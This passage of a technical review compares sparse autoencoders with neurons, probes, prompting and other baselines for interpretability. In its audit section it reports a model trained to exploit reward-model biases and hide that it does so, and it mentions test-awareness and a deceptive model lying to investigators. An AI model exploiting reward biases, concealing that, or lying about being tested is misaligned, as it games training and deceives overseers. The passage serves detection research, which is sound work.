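By this standard, the residual-stream coordinates in the 2023 comparison were a weak baseline, because they are not neurons and there is little reason to expect the network's features to align with them.

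### How to rank neurons

Moving the measurement closed only part of the gap. When Arora and colleagues ranked units with integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. This method moves a unit in steps from its value on the counterfactual sentence to its value on the original one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the unit's value. Their version used ten steps, each requiring a backward pass.

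They then tried RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one backward pass. RelP fixes the attention weights, the scaling in each normalisation layer, and the nonlinear factor in each neuron at their values on the current input, which makes the network much closer to linear. A unit's score is the change in its value times its gradient in this simplified network.

One correction is necessary because a neuron in a modern MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If these are 2x and 3x, the neuron's activation is 6x². At x = 1 the activation is 6 but the gradient is 12, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient wherever such a multiplication occurs.

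With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAEs. The simplified network was used only for the ranking, and the final tests used the original model. RelP also slightly improved circuits of latents from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not from SAEs trained on the residual stream.

The treatment of error terms favoured the SAEs. Arora and colleagues followed Marks and colleagues in allowing an SAE's error term into a circuit as a single unit if the term scored high enough. Neurons have no reconstruction error to add back, but they still matched the SAEs.

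The finding is less certain in other settings. On two Gemma 2 models, circuits of MLP activations were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but Arora and colleagues describe the activation circuits as approaching or competitive with SAE circuits, not better. RelP's advantage also depends on the units being ranked. On a benchmark for ranking whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and a simpler method that uses one ordinary gradient both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking.

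### Pruned neurons and transcoders

A similar problem affected comparisons with transcoders. A transcoder is a close relative of an SAE that predicts an MLP block's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. Anthropic's circuit-tracing researchers reported that transcoders beat neurons at every level of sparsity. Arora and colleagues note that the neuron baseline kept the neurons with the strongest activations and did not apply the same gradient-based tracing to them.

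Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reproduced the poor result for neurons on Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the strongest activations in each layer, the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean. They then trained a single linear map to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although reconstruction was still worse. They concluded that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

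The corrected neurons are a trained baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained the map partly on the difference in predictions, the measure on which neurons did better. Transcoders usually train on reconstruction, so a fair comparison would add the same kind of map to the transcoder.

Their other main result, which doesn't depend on the map, is that many transcoder latents are copies of neurons, meaning that they read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of the 13 public transcoders they studied, these latents typically accounted for around half of all latent activations. In the earlier replication, by contrast, 92% of latents were spread over many neurons, but that study used a tiny model and an SAE rather than a transcoder.

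Shabalin and Piotrowski also say that only the neuron-like latents recur when they train a transcoder again with a different random seed. Their counts support a weaker claim:

| Latents in the transcoder | Recur with another seed | Recur and match a neuron | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

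In the widest transcoder, more than half of the recurring latents did not match a neuron. Those that did were active more often, so they still accounted for about three quarters of the recurring latents' activations.

### How sparse are the neurons themselves?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without an SAE. This mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides each MLP block into many small ones, called experts, and runs only a few on each token. When the team ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

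A 2.9% rise in loss from 2.0 corresponds to 48% of the original training compute on the invented scaling curve, where an SAE loss of 2.2 corresponded to 11%. By that measure, the pruned model loses much less than a typical SAE, but it also keeps far more units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer. The test also left untouched one expert that runs on every token, and counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

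inneratom-ai applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
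| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Whether neurons are becoming sparser therefore depends on whether the researcher reports the share or the count. The count is more relevant for someone who wants to read everything the model does on a token.

A sparsity result like this also needs a random-direction control, because weak activations contribute little in any basis. A random mixture of thousands of neurons is roughly normally distributed, so the strongest 7.8% of its values carry about 38% of the total squared size, and even random directions would look somewhat sparse. The evidence that neurons are sparse is therefore how much more concentrated their activations are than those of random directions.

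Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. These baselines address a problem that dates back to at least 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. If random directions can be described as well as neurons can, good descriptions of neurons are not evidence that neurons are special.

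A language model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison because even the description "sports" could separate a passage about tennis serves from most random passages. Other passages about sports would make a harder test. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

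### Why the ratings changed

These results look very different from the median score of 0 in 2023, but both the models and the questions differ. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata, who is also at Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. He adds that the figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job.

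Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect of the first choice by testing how well the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably lower when it sampled the full range, as the 2023 rater did.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector, its column in the down projection, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in unrelated text about who wrote one of the Gospels.

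In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't contradict the 2023 ratings, because a neuron that is active on ten unrelated topics could fail a test based on its inputs and still pass this test of its outputs. Comparing the 1% with a figure for SAEs would require running the same output test on SAE latents.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

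The second post in the series, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the words that their outputs promote. Shone and Dunlap did not train a new model or label any examples for the task.

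The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, using a neuron's output vector in place of a trained direction worked about as well as the trained methods. Neurons are a useful baseline for SAEs, between keyword search and supervised classifiers. An SAE meant to detect harmful text without labels should at least beat the neurons.

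A comparison between neurons and SAE latents has to use the same selection procedure for both. If a capable agent searches hundreds of thousands of neurons for the best match to "phishing email", the same agent should search the SAE's latents. Otherwise, one set may score higher because it was searched better, not because its units are better.

Neurons are easier than SAE latents to compare before and after finetuning, because the same neurons exist in both versions of the model. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to find the neurons behind hidden behaviours, which helped an auditor discover those behaviours. An SAE trained on the original model may fit the finetuned one poorly, and training another SAE produces new latents that the researcher has to match to the old ones.

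### The cancellation objection

A small neuron circuit can score well because the effects of the ablated neurons happen to cancel out, even if each effect is large. A commenter on the pruning study raised this problem, which applies to any circuit test.

Suppose a model prefers the correct verb by 4 points and a circuit contributes all 4. Outside the circuit, ten neurons each add 1 point and ten each subtract 1. Ablating those 20 neurons leaves the preference at 4, and ablating the circuit reduces it to 0. The circuit therefore scores perfectly on faithfulness and completeness, even though the absolute effects of the neurons outside it add up to 20 points.

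One way to detect this is to ablate a random half of the neurons outside the circuit. If those neurons did nothing, the preference would not change. In the example, ablating 10 of the 20 at random typically shifts the preference by about 2.3 points, more than half its total value.

This problem is less likely to affect Arora and colleagues' circuits than the pruned ones. Arora and colleagues score each neuron separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, whereas a pruning search adjusts the whole set until the loss is low, so it can find combinations whose effects cancel. Testing on new sentence pairs also helps, but the new sentences use the same templates, so the test would miss a cancellation that holds across a template.

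A later Goodfire study gives some evidence that such interactions are real. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested this group on 8,000 prompts that end in "an" and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved (the KL divergence, where 0 means no change).

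| Ablated in the six layers | Median change |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All neurons except four that often matter | 3.15 |
| All neurons except those four and the six | 0.053 |

Keeping the six neurons preserves the prediction almost perfectly. But removing only those six harms the prediction more than removing them along with nearly all the others. Some of the other neurons apparently make the prediction worse when the six are missing, so they are not inert, even though the last row alone would suggest that they are.

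Shilov and colleagues also ablated six random neurons, which left most predictions nearly unchanged. This is a lenient control, since most of the 86,016 neurons in those layers do little on any given prompt. Six neurons with similarly strong activations would be a stricter control.

### Narrow tasks and complex behaviour

Subject-verb agreement is a simple skill, and success on it may not carry over to harder behaviour. Shilov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence so far. They used 10 million prompts to find groups of neurons and another 10 million to test them. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts. The figure fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Some of the remaining prompts may involve computations that use many neurons, and the search may have missed some groups.

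These percentages depend on the prompts, which came mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this concern about Goodfire's other work. The post notes that researchers wanted to explain models partly to understand and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. Average results on ordinary text give little information about those situations.

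Arora and colleagues studied one task that requires an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to work out that the state is Texas and then recall Austin. They found 257 neurons with high scores and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of five of the groups altered the model's top answer as expected.

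This shows that individual neurons can carry recognisable steps of reasoning, but not that the 23 neurons explain the answer, because the researchers chose them by hand and also chose how strongly to change each group. A suitable control would change random groups of the other 234 neurons, with the same freedom to choose the strength. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

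### Where trained dictionaries still do better

Sparse dictionaries, such as SAEs and transcoders, have their clearest advantage on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the unit chosen for each phrase contained that phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. The neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988 for detecting the phrases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They responded to something that was common in the phrase's examples but not specific to it.

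This gap was smaller in Gemma 4 26B A4B, probably because this mixture-of-experts model has many more neurons. Its neurons matched the phrase 20.1% of the time. On a standard set of 113 classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as the transcoders on all eight models tested. The tasks where transcoders did better were again mostly about two-word phrases.

Trained dictionaries also have an advantage in early layers. Few transcoder latents there match a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski think this may be because early neurons respond to more unrelated things. Attention outputs and the residual stream have no neurons to use directly, so SAEs there are compared with PCA and ICA or with neurons elsewhere in the network.

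SAEs can also give a shorter description of a single token. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60 needs about 1,260 bits per token if each activation value takes 7 bits. The 320 neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept need about 6,080 bits per layer, even if the reader already knows which experts ran. The SAE's description is shorter partly because it leaves more out, so the comparison is fair only if both damage the model's predictions equally. To show an advantage over neurons in circuits, an SAE would have to produce smaller circuits that are equally faithful without error nodes. The neurons in that comparison would need to be measured before the down projection and ranked by the same method as the latents.

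## Probes, prompting and other task methods as baselines for sparse autoencoders

Neurons and principal components, like an SAE's latents, break activations into parts. But many people want an SAE for practical tasks that other tools can do directly, such as flagging phishing emails or making a model write about baseball. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs should be tested against these tools. If SAEs help researchers understand a model, they should improve results on a real task that is hard to fake.

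A task score is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Suppose an SAE has one perfect latent for Italy and another for Spain, and the task is to detect text about either country, with half of the positive examples about each. The Italy latent alone has an AUC of 0.75 (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half). A probe trained on labelled examples could reach 1, even though nothing is wrong with the SAE's latents. A classifier that counts words could also do well, but it contains no information about the network.

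Steering is closer to a test of faithfulness. If adding a latent's direction makes the model write about Italy, that direction can cause such text, but the model may use other directions when it writes about Italy without steering.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with 13 other methods on both tasks. They used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with public SAEs for those layers. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from descriptions that language models had written for the SAE's latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly matched it.

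Each concept had 144 training examples. For half of them, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included the concept, and for the other half, Gemma wrote ordinary responses. About 72 more examples tested detection. Some of these were hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, such as "bank" in "river bank" when the concept is finance.

For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean:

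Score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. The researchers chose the strength using five instructions and reported the score on the other five.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4o-mini rates the text, or writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
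| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | Retrains all the weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
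| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, chosen with labels | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Takes the main direction of the differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | Takes the first principal component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
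| Supervised steering vector | Trains a direction that makes the positive responses more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | Trains a classifier on word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | Attributes a classifier's output to tokens | 0.426 | – |
| Gradient-times-input | Does the same with a single gradient | 0.246 | – |

Prompting scored highest on steering, mostly because of its results on the larger model, where it scored 1.07 and LoReFT scored about 0.77. Their scores on the smaller model were almost the same. Difference-in-means had the highest average on detection, but its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant.

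The SAE did worse than difference-in-means on detection mostly because the wrong latent was picked. Choosing the latent with labels instead of by its description closed 90% of the gap. Part of that gain may come from having thousands of latents to choose from, as with frozen SAEs on probing tasks. Wu, Arora and colleagues accept that the descriptions are partly responsible, because they often concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

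The detection scores are also weak evidence about Gemma. The bag of words and GPT-4o-mini both score above 0.91 without using Gemma's activations. A method that uses the activations has to beat those scores to show that the activations add information beyond the text, and difference-in-means beats the bag of words by only 0.028.

Methods that detected concepts well often steered the model poorly. The linear probe had almost the best detection score but steered worse than the SAE, and using labels to choose the SAE latent slightly lowered its steering score. A direction can separate two sets of activations by relying on features that correlate with a concept but don't cause the model to write about it.

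Difference-in-means beat SAEs on steering, but both scored low. A method would average 0.165 if about one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. At the later layer of the larger model, difference-in-means scored 0.158 and the SAE 0.140. The comparison didn't include steering with a random direction, so it isn't clear how much of either score could be matched by pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction. The SAEs for the 2B model also came from the version without instruction training, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

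### Better latents, better labels or easier concepts

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) set out to show that SAEs can steer much better than this. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent-tag pair, they tested how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the latent predicts the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that scored low on a separate estimate of steering ability, then kept the 50 best pairs.

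They steered Gemma-2-9B by holding one latent at a fixed activation and scored the answers with the AxBench rule. With tags from several forums, SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They also reran prompting on the same tags, and it still scored higher than the SAEs.

The latents and their labels, the tuning of the steering strength, and the concepts all changed at once. Tuning probably explains little of the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench applied one strength to all latents, but the AxBench paper states that it chose the strength separately for each method and concept. The newer study tuned more carefully, on 15 instructions at a time instead of five, but its scores for 100 random latents with their old descriptions were largely consistent with those in AxBench. Holding the latent at a fixed value is also an unlikely cause, since the SAE's average score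 fell from 0.165 to 0.088 when Wu, Arora and colleagues tried it.

Easier concepts explain some of the gain. "Baseball" is simpler than an AxBench concept like "error messages related to system calls and file operations", and prompting also scored higher on the new tags. A prompt doesn't use latents, so better latents can't have caused that rise. The difference in difficulty weakens the comparison with LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts are harder, and didn't train LoRA on the new tags.

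The remaining gain seems to come from the latents and labels. On the concept rating alone, steering nearly matched prompting, which it had not done with the old descriptions. A ceiling effect could account for part of this, since the rating stops at 2 and prompting has less room to improve. In an ablation, the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their old descriptions, which is cleaner evidence that the choice of latents matters. The separate estimate of steering ability and the SAE's L0 each made only a modest difference.

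Keeping the 50 best pairs also selects the concepts that the SAE handles best. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs the SAE to have a good latent for it, and this experiment doesn't measure how often it does. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with public SAEs. To separate the causes, the researchers could train LoRA and difference-in-means on the same tagged posts, and use tags to choose latents for the original AxBench concepts.

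The judge adds some noise. In one answer steered towards Spain, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge rated the concept 0. Mistakes like this may lower steering's scores more than prompting's, because a prompt usually makes the model name the concept outright.

### Sparse probing and a better set of ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for situations where SAEs should have an advantage at detection. If latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns than one built on thousands of raw activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran most of their tests on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

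The SAE probe is a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents that differ most between the two classes. The ordinary probes, which use the raw activations, are logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar examples), XGBoost and a small neural network. There were ten settings to choose from for each ordinary method.

The researchers then measured how adding SAE probes to the other methods changed test performance. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes available and once without. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while the SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.88. Adding the SAE probe lowers the recorded score from 0.89 to 0.88, because the SAE probe is chosen for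 its higher validation score. Choosing the probe by its test score would hide such losses, because adding a method could then never lower the recorded score.

| Condition | How they created it | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight loss on average |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
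| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with changes such as translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

A latent can fail on shifted data because its description is broader than what it detects. In one of the shifted datasets, a latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the researchers translated the test text into French, where it did not activate on the phrase at all.

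An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes. It used one dataset and took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. Its ordinary probe also used the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations across the text. This is a weak baseline because the residual stream has no privileged basis and the maximums can come from unrelated tokens.

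Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger one, which learns two directions, q and v:

Score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q

Here xₜ is the activation on token t, and the softmax turns the values xₜ · q into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe can therefore learn how much weight to give each token (through q) and what to detect in the activations (through v).

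| SAE probe | Ordinary probes | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either | Last token or weighted tokens | 8.7% |

The win rate rose to 19.6% because only the SAE was allowed to read the whole text. The percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60, so the stronger baseline removed about five wins. Those five are enough to undermine a general claim for SAE probes but too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

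SAEs also helped find faults in two datasets, though logistic regression revealed the same faults. One SAE latent, active on ungrammatical text, pointed to mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset. Another, active on punctuation, exposed an accidental clue in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. The researchers found both faults with the SAE first, so they already knew what to look for when they examined the logistic regression probes.

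Doing worse than probes doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder's latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over an ordinary probe. Researchers need an upper reference made of features to find out how well good features would do.

### Supervised dictionaries as an upper reference

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for the task in which GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Earlier circuit research suggested that three facts matter: the name that should come next (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). Their supervised dictionary describes an activation a as a sum with one vector for each fact:

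a ≈ average activation + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Suppose one coordinate averages 1 over all sentences, 3 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John. The Mary vector is then +2 at that coordinate and the John vector is −2. To change John to Mary, the researcher subtracts the John vector and adds the Mary vector, which raises the coordinate by 4. This leaves the information about order unchanged if the facts are stored separately.

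This dictionary has the same form as an SAE, because both rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions. A probe or a prompt doesn't, so when one of them beats an SAE, the cause could be that no sparse sum of directions would work. The supervised dictionary did well on this task, which rules out that explanation here. Makelov and colleagues ran three tests:

1. **Approximation.** They replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the preference for the right name survived. They also removed the reconstruction and kept only the error, to see whether the preference disappeared.
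2. **Control.** They changed a name or the order by removing one latent and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation from the changed sentence.
3. **Interpretability.** They checked whether each latent was active on a recognisable set of sentences, such as those where the answer is Mary.

An SAE could do well on the control test just by having one latent for every combination of names and order, because swapping that single latent would replace everything in the activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, and used the supervised edits as the reference.

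Results depended on the SAE's design and training data. When trained on sentences from the task, SAEs of the original design did well on approximation but much worse than the supervised dictionary on control. SAEs trained on general web text did poorly on both. Gated and TopK SAEs, two later designs, came close to the supervised dictionary on control when trained on task sentences. A version with a frozen decoder was much worse, so the learned directions mattered here. Many latents were also easy to interpret, but Makelov and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

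The newer SAE designs changed the paper's conclusion. The abstract of the 2024 version reported that SAEs were worse than supervised features at controlling the model, while the 2025 version describes the newer designs as competitive. Poor results from one SAE design are therefore weak evidence against SAEs in general.

The successful SAEs had advantages, though. They were trained only on sentences from the task, and the TopK version had exactly three active latents, the same number as the supervised dictionary. They did best when the researchers picked latents using the target activation, which amounts to using the answer, and less well when the researchers picked latents by their interpretation. The supervised dictionary is also limited because researchers chose the three facts. An SAE that divided the task differently could be just as faithful and still score lower on control.

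### Whether labels give an unfair advantage

*Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, and says the negative results all come from tasks where the concept is already known. AxBench and probing tasks both supply the concept in advance. A hospital that wants to learn which unexpected features of patients' notes predict an illness needs a method that finds the concepts, and a probe can't be trained for a concept that nobody has thought of. On this view, SAEs may still be worth using for discovery even if they lose to a probe trained on labelled data.

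The division between known and unknown concepts has exceptions. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) represents each document by each latent's highest activation in that document. It reports that SAEs match or beat other methods at retrieving documents with a given property, a task where the user names the concept.

For known concepts, there is little reason not to compare SAEs with methods that use labels, because labels have become cheap. Wu, Arora and colleagues estimate that training ReFT-r1 for one concept costs about $0.008, including the 144 examples, so 16,000 concepts would cost about $130. Although SAEs are trained without labels, people usually use labels to find the latent they need, and most tests of SAEs do the same. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to tags, and Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents by the difference between two labelled classes.

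Faulty labels can also mislead a probe. In the grammar dataset, a vote among three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression and the SAE latent for ungrammatical text were about equally accurate overall when judged by that vote, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote disagreed with the original label. The probe had learned from the faulty labels, while the SAE was trained without them.

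If the claim is about discovery, the baselines should not use labels either. Suitable baselines include neurons and a language model that reads the texts and suggests patterns. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did. Every method should get the same help in turning its output into words.

### An audit with a hidden answer

Discovery is hard to score because nobody knows in advance what there is to discover. One solution is to hide something in a model and give investigators different tools to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used such a test for a new Anthropic method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a short text and another that turns the text back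 into an activation. Researchers train both to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents readable text as an advantage over SAEs, whose outputs are still complex.

The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of this behavior, which was that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them. The agent had various combinations of four tools: conversation with the model, an SAE, an NLA and a search of the training data.

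Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without any training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any combination. Their latents revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found.

The training-data search was a strong baseline in one setting. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, often found it almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they mostly searched the later data. A baseline's strength therefore also depends on how well the agent uses it.

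The comparison between the NLA and the SAE was uneven. Both were trained on general text, but only the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on text about the Oxford study. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, would be a closer baseline for the NLA because it can start from the same copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles for other tests, where a simpler training method was often competitive with starting from an NLA, but they did not include one among the audit's four main tools.

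They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules gave too little. They tuned the new rules on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then used the same rules for all runs. Reporting scores under the old rules too would have shown how much the change favoured NLAs.

Success in the audit doesn't show that each explanation is faithful. NLAs make false claims about the text, such as quoting sentences that are not in it, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. An investigator can still succeed in the audit by using such explanations as leads to check.

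### Whether a prompt is a fair rival

If a paper presents SAEs as a practical way to control a model's writing, prompting belongs in the comparison, and SAEs have not matched it so far. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering, because instruction training prepares a model to follow prompts. They describe steering with latents as a controlled form of damage to the model. But a user who wants answers about baseball has no reason to care how the model learned to give them.

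The prompt's score is irrelevant to the claim that a latent represents baseball, because a prompt can produce perfect text about baseball without showing which activations were involved. Random directions and difference-in-means are better baselines for that claim because they change the same activations in the same way.

Prompts are least reliable when the model may not cooperate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA explanations with Claude Opus 4.6's own text, looking in both for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The explanations showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's text did so on only one, a blackmail scenario. In that scenario, reading the text worked better than the NLA, which they had applied to only 50 random tokens per transcript. Ordinary coding sessions had a rate of 4%, so results just above 5% are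 weak evidence of suspicion.

A simpler baseline would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question could prompt the model to work out something it had not considered while answering, and because a deceptive model could lie. Both are good reasons to doubt the model's answer, but the researchers did not run this comparison. It would have needed only one extra question per transcript, and the cases where the two methods disagreed would have been worth investigating.

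## Running the comparison fairly and reporting it

Many unfair comparisons come from choices that researchers make after seeing some of the scores. A safer order is to state the claim, pick the comparison method that could refute it, fix the metrics and replacement values, give each method the same resources, run every comparison, and report all the results.

### From the claim to the test

The claim determines which baseline matters. If a paper claims that an SAE's latents reflect what a network has learned, comparing the SAE with one trained on a randomised network could refute the claim. Comparing the SAE with a probe could refute a claim that it is a good detector of harmful text.

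Some comparisons can't refute the claim they are meant to test. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. The shuffle barely changed the SAE's score for probing with five latents (0.858 before, 0.857 after), because probing uses only the encoder. On an editing test, the score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The shuffled SAE is therefore a useful control for claims about editing, but not for claims about probing.

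The claim should also determine the metric. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a classifier gives a film review with no informative words a 50% probability of being positive. Adding "superb" or "excellent" raises the probability by 30 percentage points, adding both raises it no more than adding one, and adding "recommend" raises it by 10. A review containing all three words therefore gets a probability of 90%.

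| Selected word | Output without it | Output from it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| recommend | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

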